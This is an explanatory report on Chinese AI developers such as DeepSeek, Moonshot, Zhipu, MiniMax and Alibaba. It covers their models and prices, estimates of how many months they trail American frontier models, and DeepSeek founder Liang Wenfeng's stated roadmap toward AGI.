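# Chinese AI Companies: AGI Ambitions, Cheap Models and the Race with Western Labs

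## What do "frontier", "trailing-edge" and "AGI" mean for Chinese AI companies?

More than ten Chinese companies build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Most of the world first noticed them in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a small laboratory in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that came close to the best American reasoning systems at a fraction of the price. Chinese developers have since become known for models that are cheap to use, often free to download, and some months behind the best American ones. Several of these companies also say they want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an unusual goal for companies known for low prices. People who study them disagree about how the low prices and the AGI goal fit together, partly because companies and journalists use key terms loosely.

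### The vocabulary

A frontier model is at or near the highest general capability that any developer has shown by a given date, so a model at the frontier in July can be well below it by December without having changed. A trailing-edge model falls short of the best capability of its date, and its developer offers it because it costs less to train or run. The term "trailing-edge" comes from chipmaking, where factories keep making older designs for cars and washing machines, often profitably, long after newer processes exist.

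Companies use the word "frontier" more freely. DeepSeek's website applies it to the company's main models without qualification (DeepSeek, 2026). In December 2026, MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, claimed that its M4 model was at the "intelligence frontier of both Chinese and open-source models", a comparison that excludes every closed American system. M4 trails the worldwide frontier, and MiniMax concedes that the gap is considerable, according to Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026).

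AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, which is close to the definition in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Each company defines it differently, so a company's stated pursuit of AGI is hard to interpret without knowing what it would count as success. Brookings found the idea less prominent among Chinese developers than American ones, with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions.

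A model reads and writes text in tokens, units of roughly a short word. Developers usually charge per million tokens, with a higher rate for the text the model writes than for the text a customer sends in. M4, for example, costs $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.10 per million output tokens. Chinese officials have begun to treat the token as an economic statistic. *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze, and a new word* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the National Data Administration counted 140 trillion tokens a day across China in early 2026, up from 100 billion at the start of 2024.

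Compute is the chips and running time that a company needs to train, test and serve its models. Engineers often measure it in individual arithmetic operations, called FLOP. The same chips may have to do all three jobs, so a company that serves more customers can have less compute left to train its next model.

Training produces a very large set of numbers called parameters, or weights. A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download and run them. Developers that keep the weights closed sell access through their own services. Many recent Chinese models also use a design called a mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model processes each token. M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters but uses only 66 billion of them for each token. The smaller number largely determines how much arithmetic each token requires, so a very large model can still be fairly cheap to run.

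### The companies

Four start-ups focus mainly on research on their own models. Liang set up DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. The company is private and does not publish accounts, and its main model family runs from V3 to V4.1. Moonshot AI, a private company in Beijing, makes the Kimi models, and its backers include Alibaba and the venture firm HongShan. A funding round in January 2026 valued Moonshot at $10 billion. The Geek, in *Moonshot представила Kimi K3.1 Pro*, relayed an October Bloomberg report of a round valuing it at about $50 billion, with a Hong Kong listing to follow in early 2027.

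Zhipu and MiniMax have already sold shares in Hong Kong, so they publish their accounts. Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, makes the GLM models. In 2025 it had revenue of 724 million yuan ($104.8 million) and lost 4.7 billion yuan, about 6.5 times its revenue. MiniMax, which makes the M-series language models and the Hailuo video generator, had revenue of $79 million, 70% of it from outside China, and an adjusted loss of $250 million. Caixin Global's *China's AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways* (2025) placed Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot among six "AI Tigers". Of the other three, 01.AI stopped training foundation models in mid-2024, Baichuan began to retreat into healthcare at the end of that year, and StepFun still trains its own models and supplies phone makers.

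The large platforms are much richer, and AI is one line of business among several:

- Alibaba, a listed e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models. Its AI-related products brought in 17.92 billion yuan ($2.67 billion) in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips*. That is about 25 times what Zhipu earned in the whole of 2025.
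- ByteDance, the private owner of TikTok, lives largely on advertising. Its Doubao models power China's most popular chatbot, its Seedance models make video, and it keeps most of its models closed.
- Tencent, also listed, earns its money from games, advertising, payments and cloud services around the WeChat messaging app. Its models carry the name Hunyuan, now often shortened to Hy.
- Baidu, a listed search company, makes the Ernie models and sells them to businesses through its cloud.

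Newer entrants have come from other industries. Xiaomi, a listed maker of phones and cars, has the MiMo models, and Meituan, a listed food-delivery company, has LongCat. The game studio miHoYo is also building models. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compared this to Apple, DoorDash and Epic Games all setting out to build language models from scratch. All three Chinese companies fund this work from their main businesses, so none of them depends on revenue from its models.

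### Releases, January 2025 to December 2026

- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1.
- July 2025: Moonshot releases Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters. K2.5 follows in January 2026.
- April to July 2026: developers are still waiting for DeepSeek V4 in mid-April. DeepSeek then publishes a preview with open weights, and on 31 July it opens the finished V4-Flash to outside developers, as Liu (2026), in *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements*, reported.
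- June 2026: Zhipu releases GLM-5.2, the first Chinese model to reach the global top three on a major benchmark, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model*.
- July 2026: Moonshot releases Kimi K3 and publishes its 2.8 trillion parameters on the 27th. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranks it third in the world, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) noted.
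- August 2026: Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-Max.
- September and October 2026: DeepSeek releases V4.1-Flash on 10 September and an improved version on 17 October. A week later Moonshot has Kimi K3.1 Pro on sale and promises the weights by 4 November, according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*.
- November 2026: Baidu previews Ernie 5.5 Flash on the 12th, and Tencent brings out Hy4 and the smaller Hy4 flash. Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max on the 16th and keeps its weights closed. Zhipu follows with GLM-5.4 on the 23rd.
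- December 2026: MiniMax unveils M4 on the 3rd. The next day Alibaba publishes the weights of a small model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, as Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances* reported.

### Capability against cost

Frontier models are the most capable ones, regardless of price. A less capable model may still be the best buy at its price, provided that no other model is both cheaper and more capable. If one is, customers have little reason to choose the weaker model.

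Artificial Analysis publishes a chart that compares models by ability and price. In the summer of 2026, people in the industry began calling one region of it the "DeepSeek death zone". Los Angeles Times' *China's AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a 'death zone'* described this as the area below and to the right of DeepSeek's V4 Flash, where a rival either charges more for the same ability or offers less for the same money. In Artificial Analysis's tests, one complex task cost $0.03 with V4 Flash and $3.15 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, or 105 times as much. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max were all above the zone because they performed better than V4 Flash.

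The same customer can pay for both frontier and trailing-edge models. Dermot McGrath, who runs a consultancy in Shanghai, told the paper that he has Anthropic's Claude Code draft the plan for a large research job and then has DeepSeek carry it out. He wouldn't have done this a few months earlier, when Chinese models were less reliable at long tasks. The frontier model does the part where capability matters most, and the trailing-edge model's lower price makes it worth using for the rest.

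Models' relative positions also change, sometimes because a company's new model displaces its older one. When DeepSeek launched V4.1-Flash in September, it judged the new model better than its larger V4-Pro on performance, cost and speed, and within days it began to redirect V4-Pro customers to the cheaper model. The most capable models have advanced faster. In late November, Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 on its general index and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese entry, at 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, though the firm had changed its method in the preceding weeks.

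"Frontier" and "trailing-edge" describe models better than companies, because one company can sell models at several levels. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters and scored 75.7 in the company's own coding tests, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 74.2. Nobody outside Alibaba had verified those scores when Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model* reported them. If they are accurate, Alibaba sells a model near the frontier, in coding at least. It also offers Qwen4-35B-A3B, whose name indicates 35 billion parameters, for people who want to run a small model on their own machines. Tencent's models cover a similar range by price. A million output tokens cost 18 yuan at Hy4's list price and 2 yuan with Hy4 flash.

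### Choice, constraint or sequence

People offer three explanations for why so many Chinese models are at the cheap end of the market. They differ on what a company would do if it had ten times as many chips.

The companies may simply prefer to build cheap models. The Brookings analysis gives this choice explanation considerable support. In this account, Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and getting AI into cars, phones and robots. They give models away to attract developers and then sell services around them, and Beijing's industrial policy encourages this. Such a company would use most of its new chips to serve customers. Prices would fall and its models would appear in more products, but its largest training run would grow only modestly. It would accept being behind on capability as long as its customers did.

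The constraint explanation is that the companies would build at frontier scale if they had enough chips and money. Brookings also takes this view, citing American export controls and thinner finances. MiniMax subtitled its M4 announcement "The Intelligence Frontier Under Compute Constraints" and named scarce high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, as a primary limit on its research. If this explanation is right, companies with ten times the chips would immediately use them for larger training runs. They would release models faster, and prices would move towards American levels as capability rose. Much of their current work on saving memory would become unnecessary, and the cheap models might survive only as a sideline.

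Under the sequence explanation, cheap models are a stage on the way to AGI. A laboratory can test a new design at small scale before it commits to an expensive run, and DeepSeek presents V4.1-Flash this way, as the smallest member of a family designed to scale up. Low running costs also help with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that score well, because the company can afford more attempts. MiniMax credits M4's efficiency with letting it do such training "at massive scale and low cost". With ten times the chips, a company on this path would enlarge the design it had already tested and put compute into research that no customer had asked for. It would also keep selling its cheap models for the income and users they bring.

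The choice explanation is the easiest to distinguish from the others because it predicts that new chips will go to serving customers instead of training. Constraint and sequence are harder to separate because both predict a big training run. They differ only once the company has caught up. A business that had merely lacked chips would stop when customers stopped paying for more capability, while one intent on AGI would continue. The same fact can also fit more than one explanation. DeepSeek may have started its new family with the smallest model because that was the sensible order of work, or because it lacked the chips for anything larger. The answer may also differ between companies, since Baidu and DeepSeek make money in such different ways.

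No Chinese company has had a tenfold increase in compute, but some now face a smaller cut. On 19 November 2026 a US rule took effect that restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, says that Moonshot, which rents much of its compute abroad, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Such a delay would be evidence that Chinese companies don't trail purely by choice. Zhipu's next flagship, GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, is already late, but this is weak evidence about the chip shortage because one of Reuters' sources attributed the delay partly to American companies' defences against distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs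 of a stronger one.

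## How far behind the frontier are Chinese models?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models about four to seven months behind the best American ones, although on one popular index the gap in July was under two months. Testers give models the same tasks, and analysts convert the difference in their scores into time. The result depends on the tasks, the conversion method and, to a surprising degree, the day the comparison is made.

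### Turning scores into months

The most useful scores for measuring this gap come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many separate benchmarks. Epoch uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the capability at which a model would score 50%, and a slope, which is how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch finds the capability figure for each model that best predicts all of its results. This puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150.

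There are two ways to turn an ECI score into a lag. The date method counts the time since a leading model first reached the follower's score. The rate method divides the gap in points by the frontier's rate of progress, which Epoch puts at 14 points a year since September 2024.

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, for example, was about five months behind the American frontier by either method. It scored 156.4 when the best American model, Claude Fable 5, had 162.5, a gap of about 6 points. At 14 points a year, the frontier covers that gap in about five months. The date method compares Qwen3.8-Max's release date with that of the first American model to score at least 156.4. That model, GPT-5.4 Pro, came out on 5 March 2026, 150 days before Qwen3.8-Max on 2 August.

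Moonshot's Kimi K3 had the highest score of any Chinese model in Epoch's data of 1 September 2026, at 157.3. By both methods, it was 4.4 months behind the frontier on the day of its release. The table shows the same calculation for three other Chinese models, using the same data.

| Model | Release (2026) | ECI | First American model to score as high | Lag by date | Lag by rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
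| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 4.4 months | 4.4 months |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 August | 156.4 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 4.9 months | 5.2 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (August version) | 13 August | 155.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026 | 6.2 months | 6.3 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 6.9 months | 9.0 months |

The methods agree when the frontier rises steadily and disagree when it jumps. The American record went straight from 150.3 points to 153.1 when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so no leading model ever had GLM-5.2's score of 152.0. The date method counts GLM-5.2's lag as if it had matched Gemini 3 Pro, which scored about a point higher. If we count from the last record below GLM-5.2's score instead, the lag is 8.3 months, much closer to the 9.0 from the rate method.

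The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. The date method would put the model about seven months behind if its true score were at the bottom of that range, and just under three months behind if it were at the top. The lag in months also depends on how fast the frontier is rising. Before reasoning models arrived in late 2024, it rose by 6 points a year, and at that pace Qwen3.8-Max's 6-point gap would have been a year.

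The estimated lag also depends on the day it is measured. On 15 July the best Chinese model was Qwen3.7-Max, about seven months behind by the date method. Kimi K3 came out the next day and cut the lag to 4.4 months. By 1 September the lag had grown to 5.9 months because time had passed without a stronger Chinese model. A company that publishes its estimate right after a big release can honestly report a much smaller gap than one that waits a few weeks, so an average over many days is more informative than any single reading.

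### What the main measurements found

Epoch AI calculated that the best Chinese models lagged the best American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025. For each day, it measured how long it had been since the leading American model was no better than that day's best Chinese model, counting scores within one point of each other as equal. The shortest lag was four months. The longest was 14 months and ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model surpassed the original GPT-4. Every model at the frontier in those three years was American. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was then eight months old.

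A newer calculation by Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, up slightly from three in an earlier study that covered January 2023 to October 2025. Some open-weight models are American, but the best ones in the 2026 period included DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2.6, so the result is a reasonable guide to the Chinese lag.

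The four-month figure depends on a generous rule. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from resampled test results and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of those recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's central score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points, or nearly seven months by the rate method. Because the same tests over the same five months support all three estimates, anyone who quotes the four-month figure should probably mention the rule behind it.

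In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models led on almost all of them. The gaps were widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more than the best DeepSeek model. Converting that gap into months would require knowing how fast scores on those tasks were rising.

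In an estimate that covered only cyber tasks, the UK AI Security Institute put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind the leading models. On ECI, the date method gives a lag of 6.9 months for GLM-5.2 and 8.5 months for the April preview of V4-Pro. If the two sets of figures are comparable, these models were somewhat closer to the frontier in cyber skills than in general capability.

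The shortest lag comes from Artificial Analysis's index, to which the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) applied the date method in July in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Kimi K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8, which was 49 days older, and Claude Fable 5, which was 37 days older, so the lag was 1.2 to 1.6 months. Fitting a smooth trend through several releases gave 2.9 months, which suggests that Kimi K3 was unusually good for a Chinese model of its date, at least on this index.

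Some reports give the gap as a percentage rather than a length of time. According to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that the top American and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart and described the gap as largely closed. Such percentages can make a real lag look trivial. Kimi K3's ECI score is about 3% below Claude Fable 5's, and the American frontier took more than four months to make that 3% gain.

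### Why the answers differ

The two indexes emphasize different skills. Artificial Analysis chooses the weights in its index, and by scaling01's count, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of it. Customers pay for these skills, and Chinese companies have worked hard on them. ECI covers a broader mix and accounts for how hard each test is. Scaling01 concluded that the Artificial Analysis index is a good measure of everyday usefulness but a poor one of general capability, which seems about right. Both indexes can be correct, because a model may be six weeks behind at fixing software and more than half a year behind at research mathematics.

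Kimi K3's results are similarly uneven. It came first on WebDev Arena, which compares models' skill at building attractive web pages, and matched Claude Fable 5 at writing efficient code for AI chips. But on FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of very hard mathematics problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

Public benchmarks also tend to overstate the ability of models trained to do well on them. A developer can raise a model's score by training it on problems similar to the published questions, which may not make it much better at anything else. Testers guard against this with held-out questions that developers never see. Epoch reports that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on these private tests, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones, and it warns that its four-month figure may be too low for this reason. Distillation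 may have a similar effect. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that distilled models can do well on particular benchmarks and less well in general, though it gives an American example, OpenAI's small "mini" models, which are weak at recalling facts.

Yao Shunyu, a prominent Chinese researcher who left OpenAI for Tencent, where he is principal AI researcher, made much the same complaint at the AGI-Next summit in Beijing in January 2026. In the translated transcript in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he says that China puts a lot of weight on leaderboards, and he praises DeepSeek for caring less about scores and more about whether a model feels good to use. He adds that Claude may not top the programming rankings, yet everyone knows it is one of the most usable models. Yao was competing with the laboratories he criticised, but his remarks fit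 Epoch's evidence from private tests.

The last difference is that testers can only score models they can use. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and its own staff had access from 24 February. Scaling01 estimated its ECI score at 161, at a time when the best model on general sale, GPT-5.3 Codex, had 156.2. On that estimate, the real American frontier in late February was nearly 5 points above the visible one, or about four months of progress. (It isn't certain that the February version was as good as the one Anthropic later described.)

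By the rate method, a hidden model like this would have added about four months to any Chinese model's lag that February. But it barely changes the date method's answer for Kimi K3, because an American laboratory would have reached K3's score on 24 February instead of 5 March. Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models too, which would offset some of this. But scaling01 argues that American laboratories test for safety more thoroughly before release, and that this alone could hide another month of their lead.

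All of these figures measure past gaps. Forecasts of when a Chinese model will match today's best American one usually show a longer gap. Scaling01 extended the Chinese trend on ECI and projected that it would reach Mythos Preview's estimated score in March 2027, 11 months after that model's launch, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months. The forecast assumes that Chinese progress continues at its recent rate, which depends on chips and money, among other things.

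### Did Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max match Claude Fable 5?

The Business Times' *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* described GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max as approaching Claude on multiple tasks, with Fable 5 still first on several leaderboards. Many people went further and concluded from the summer 2026 releases that China had caught up.

The evidence that Chinese models have caught up comes largely from Moonshot's own results. The company published scores for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. The model beat Claude Opus 4.8, then seven weeks old, on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol, then one week old, on 19. Those are strong results against such recent models. But Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12, so even the tests Moonshot chose don't show that it matched the best American model.

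The choice of benchmarks probably favoured Kimi K3 as well. Of the 35, 24 tested vision or agent tasks, and Scaling01 found none that tested serious mathematics, long documents, or cyber or biological risks. Moonshot did not have to publish tests on which its model did badly, and few companies publish such results.

Epoch's independent scores are clearer. Claude Fable 5 has 162.5 points (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8). Kimi K3's interval ends at 159.7, which barely overlaps with Fable 5's, so a tie is possible but unlikely. Qwen3.8-Max's interval ends at 158.3 and doesn't overlap. When they came out, both Chinese models were well behind Fable 5 in general capability, by four to five months on the calculations above.

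By 1 September the best Chinese models had caught up with those from Google, xAI and Meta, which had ECI scores of 157.1, 156.2 and 155.2. Kimi K3 was slightly ahead of all three, and Qwen3.8-Max was ahead of xAI's and Meta's, though these margins were well within the error. Only OpenAI and Anthropic held the American lead that summer, so a claim that Chinese models had drawn level with "American AI" was wrong about the frontier but roughly right about the rest of the American industry.

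Many users also find a model some months behind good enough. Li Jianian, a Chinese entrepreneur in Los Angeles, told the paper that GLM-5.2 was on a par with Claude for around 70% of his daily work. This is compatible with a seven-month lag, because most of his tasks don't need the best model. Yao argued the opposite at AGI-Next. If a strong model can do eight or nine of a worker's ten daily tasks and a weaker one five or six, the worker doesn't know in advance which ones the weaker model will get wrong and has to check them all. Whether the weaker model is good enough depends on how serious a mistake would be and how easy it is to spot.

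Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, thinks the belief that China is catching up has little to do with test scores. She writes that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models months behind, yet the belief has persisted. She argues that people also consider China's engineers, electricity and data, and often mistake official ambitions for achievements. Her account explains much of the political talk, but it is less fair to those who were reacting to Kimi K3 itself, since the gap did shrink sharply on the day it came out.

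### What Chinese researchers think

People who build Chinese models are often less confident about them than headline writers are. At AGI-Next, the moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said 20% and called that very optimistic. He cited the Americans' much larger supply of compute and how much of it they could use for research. Yao thought it quite likely, because Chinese teams can quickly reproduce whatever others discover. He was less sure that they would take the risks needed to discover something first.

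Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, was less cautious on the same programme. He said his company's K2 had surpassed OpenAI on core benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. On ECI, the best K2 model at the time scored 146.1 and OpenAI's best scored 155.1.

The most quoted remark came from Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist. He said some people might think China's open models had overtaken America's, but the real answer was probably that "our gap might still be widening". He added that most American models were closed, and that Chinese developers were working in the open partly to make themselves feel good. Translations differ. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) has him saying only that the gap "may not have narrowed", while Epoch's essay quotes him as saying that it may be widening.

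He had good reasons for either version. The chart below tracks the gap between the best American and best Chinese ECI scores, calculated from Epoch's September 2026 data.

| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July 2025 | o3-pro, 147.5 | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, 144.8 | 2.7 |
| 10 January 2026 (Tang's remark) | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 146.5 | 8.6 |
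| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | Kimi K2.6, 151.0 | 10.7 |
| 16 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | Kimi K3, 157.3 | 5.2 |

Tang was right about the winter and spring. The gap had tripled in the six months before he spoke, and it had widened further by late April. But he was wrong about the summer, when Kimi K3 halved it. Epoch judged in its April essay that the capability gap had stayed roughly constant over the years and probably wouldn't narrow much in the next two or three. The summer figures don't clearly contradict that, because a gap of 5.2 points is well within the previous year's range.

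Events in the autumn again supported scaling01's view. He had guessed in July that Anthropic and OpenAI had already finished training Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, and both models launched in the first days of September, just too late for Epoch's data. If the American frontier had only kept to Epoch's trend line, it would have stood at 165.3 on 3 September, which would put Kimi K3 nearly seven months behind. Artificial Analysis's index had been the most favourable to Chinese models, but its late-November scores also show them trailing, by 18 points. The firm changed its method, so these scores cannot be compared directly with July's. Still, scaling01's July trend lines for that index had Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027, which is hard to believe given a gap that large.

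## Which Chinese companies are trying to build AGI?

DeepSeek has the best claim to be trying to build AGI. Alibaba, Zhipu, Moonshot and ByteDance have also invested heavily in research that could lead to it, while Tencent and Baidu focus more on products. Almost all of these companies use the term, so it helps to compare how their leaders define AGI, when they expect it, and whether they have given up money or products to pursue it.

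Turning down a profitable product because it doesn't lead to AGI is better evidence that a company is trying to build AGI than talking about AGI is. A company that only wants to sell chatbots still has good reasons to talk about AGI, because the talk appeals to investors and researchers, but it has much less reason to give up the profit.

### DeepSeek: the two sources

Liang Wenfeng seldom speaks in public, and most of what outsiders know about his aims comes from two long conversations. In the first, in July 2024, Lily Yu interviewed him for an offshoot of the Chinese business site 36Kr. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* is the English version. Liang told her that DeepSeek's goal was AGI, which might take "two, five, or ten years" but would arrive in our lifetimes. Even his own staff disagreed about how to reach it, and the company had bet on mathematics and code, on natural language, and on multimodality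 (handling images and sound as well as text). Mathematics and code appealed to him because they are closed systems with checkable answers, so a model can teach itself to a high level, as earlier programs did with the board game Go.

In 2024, DeepSeek was the only one of China's seven main model start-ups without a consumer app. Liang was happy for other companies to build products on his models, and he had no plans to raise money. He said the American ban on advanced chips was the problem, and money never had been. He could take this position fairly easily because his hedge fund, High-Flyer, was paying for everything.

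The second conversation is longer, and its authenticity is much less certain. On 20 May 2026 Liang spent four hours online with people about to invest in DeepSeek. A transcript leaked on 23 July, according to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026). Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the transcript when the main Chinese text, *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文* ("full record of Liang Wenfeng's four-hour investor meeting"), began to circulate. Bloomberg had not verified it either, according to Fan and Li's *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (2026).

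The text also reads like a speech-recognition transcript. Sentences break off, and some words seem to have been replaced by others that sound similar. In the English version of the questions and answers by Momentum Works, a consultancy, an investor asks about a coding agent reaching the "MILES/office level". Momentum Works explains "MILES" as a DeepSeek training tool, but the question makes more sense if the investor said Mythos and Opus, two Anthropic models.

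Another reason for caution is that Liang was speaking to investors. He told them about both an enormous prize and how they would get their money back, which investors like to hear.

Even so, he probably said that AGI comes first. On 22 May, two months before the leak, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that he had told investors he would put open-source AGI research ahead of commercialisation. Fan and Li's sources said online reports of his comments had frustrated him, which suggests the reports were at least close to what he said, though a forgery might have frustrated him too. The individual numbers and phrases are less reliable than the general argument.

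### Liang's roadmap

In the transcript, Liang says that people define AGI differently and doesn't offer a formal definition. But he gives an example that makes his standard fairly clear. If a manager tells an employee who has been at the company for two months to fetch Xiao Wang, the employee knows who Wang is and goes to get him. An AI system would need someone to explain who Wang is, what his job is, where he sits and how to approach him.

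Liang thinks today's models already outperform people when the models are given complete instructions and all the relevant background. But nobody can write down everything an employee absorbs over months, so the models cannot replace the employee. An AI that could spend two months at a company and learn the job could replace them. This is roughly the usual meaning of AGI, with an emphasis on learning the work unaided.

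He describes progress as a staircase in which each step depends on the ones before it. Language models were the first step, and the Chinese transcript sets out five more:

1. **Step-by-step reasoning.** A model writes out its intermediate thinking before it answers. This was the main advance of 2025. Liang says it took models past the best people at contest mathematics and programming, but it ran up against a limit short of AGI.
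2. **Agents.** A model uses tools and works through a task over many steps. This is the step for 2026, and he expects it to reach a limit too.
3. **Continual learning.** A model keeps learning from its work, as an employee does, instead of relying on one big training run. Liang says that only a model with this ability would deserve to be called the next generation. Until then, DeepSeek can only make its models cheaper, faster and somewhat better.
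4. **AI that improves AI.** A model that can keep learning could eventually do everything people can, including the research needed to build its successor. Liang calls this the singularity, then says that the word is misleading because the change would be gradual.
5. **Robots.** AI moves into the physical world, where it can do housework and look after old people.

He prefers this order because it involves the least work. A company that started with robots would have to solve many hard problems itself, whereas AI that can do research could solve most of them for it. He says this approach means nobody at DeepSeek needs to work overtime.

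The weak point is continual learning. When an investor asked when it would arrive, Liang gave no date. He said it was a problem rather than a single technology, and might need several solutions. Asked about it again, he said nobody had found a method that really worked, although DeepSeek had many promising ideas. In 2026 he was more specific about the order of the steps than he had been in 2024, but even vaguer about timing than his earlier forecast of two to ten years.

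Another investor asked whether AGI was a process with no critical point. Liang agreed that it was, but added that progress might become non-linear because AI can speed up AI research. If each model helps its developers finish the next one sooner, progress accelerates, perhaps a great deal, even though AGI doesn't arrive on a particular day.

He said DeepSeek already works with this in mind. Its first requirement for a new model is that its own researchers find it useful, because a model that helps them will let DeepSeek build the next one sooner. The models still cannot do the research without people.

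If AI speeds up AI research, the leaders' stronger models will presumably help them first, and the gap could widen. That ought to worry a company that is months behind, but Liang doesn't sound worried. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* notes that he doesn't talk as if he were in a race, and that a follower has an interest in the race being far from over. It also notes that the possible dangers of AGI never came up in four hours, which fits its earlier observation that DeepSeek's mission statement mentions curiosity about AGI but not safety.

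The roadmap also doesn't match how DeepSeek's people spend their time. Liang said about half of the company's core researchers were labelling data, which means preparing high-quality examples for models to learn from. He said work on continual learning needs few chips and no full-time project team, and compared it to a lucky dip in which anyone might pull out the answer. So DeepSeek, like its rivals, spends most of its effort improving the current kind of model, and hopes someone has a good idea about the next kind.

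Liang told an investor who asked about "MILES/office" that the "office" target was fairly certain, but that he wouldn't yet call the other one certain. If the investor meant Mythos and Opus, Liang was fairly confident of matching Opus in coding and unsure about Mythos.

### What DeepSeek has given up

Liang lists several products that DeepSeek won't build. He thinks video and 3D generation are good businesses with no bearing on how intelligent a model can become. DeepSeek is staying out of video even though many companies rushed to copy OpenAI's Sora video model and many people assumed that an AI company had to have one. Liang also doesn't think world models, which learn to predict how an environment will behave, matter at this stage. Multimodality was one of his three bets in 2024, but he now treats it as a component, like search, that DeepSeek will add because users need it.

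He is also in no hurry to make agents for particular professions such as finance and medicine. DeepSeek will concentrate on a general-purpose agent and will put coding first, because a good coding agent can do many other things.

DeepSeek probably gave up the most money in early 2025, when it chose not to spend heavily on keeping the huge number of users that R1 had suddenly brought it around the Lunar New Year. Liang says he could have tried to build the next ByteDance or Tencent, and he accepts that this might have worked as a business, but he thought consumer apps mattered far less than AGI and compared them to sesame seeds next to a watermelon. According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek even considered shutting its consumer products, but kept them going at low cost because the users were so loyal. A handful of people run its paid model access, with no sales staff or customer service.

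Liang says that DeepSeek had little computing power in 2025, so it would have struggled to serve a mass audience anyway. But a lack of chips doesn't explain all of its restraint. He tries to keep assigned work below half of his employees' time and lets them spend the rest on research they choose, which would be hard to justify at a company intent on near-term sales.

When an investor asked Liang how he would balance AGI research against the demands of the stock market, he replied that he wanted both. He expected business customers to bring in a few hundred million dollars in 2026, and he estimated that sales of around $1 billion would cover all of DeepSeek's costs, including research. If technical progress stopped altogether, DeepSeek would devote itself to selling access to its existing models, which he thought could support a listed company on its own.

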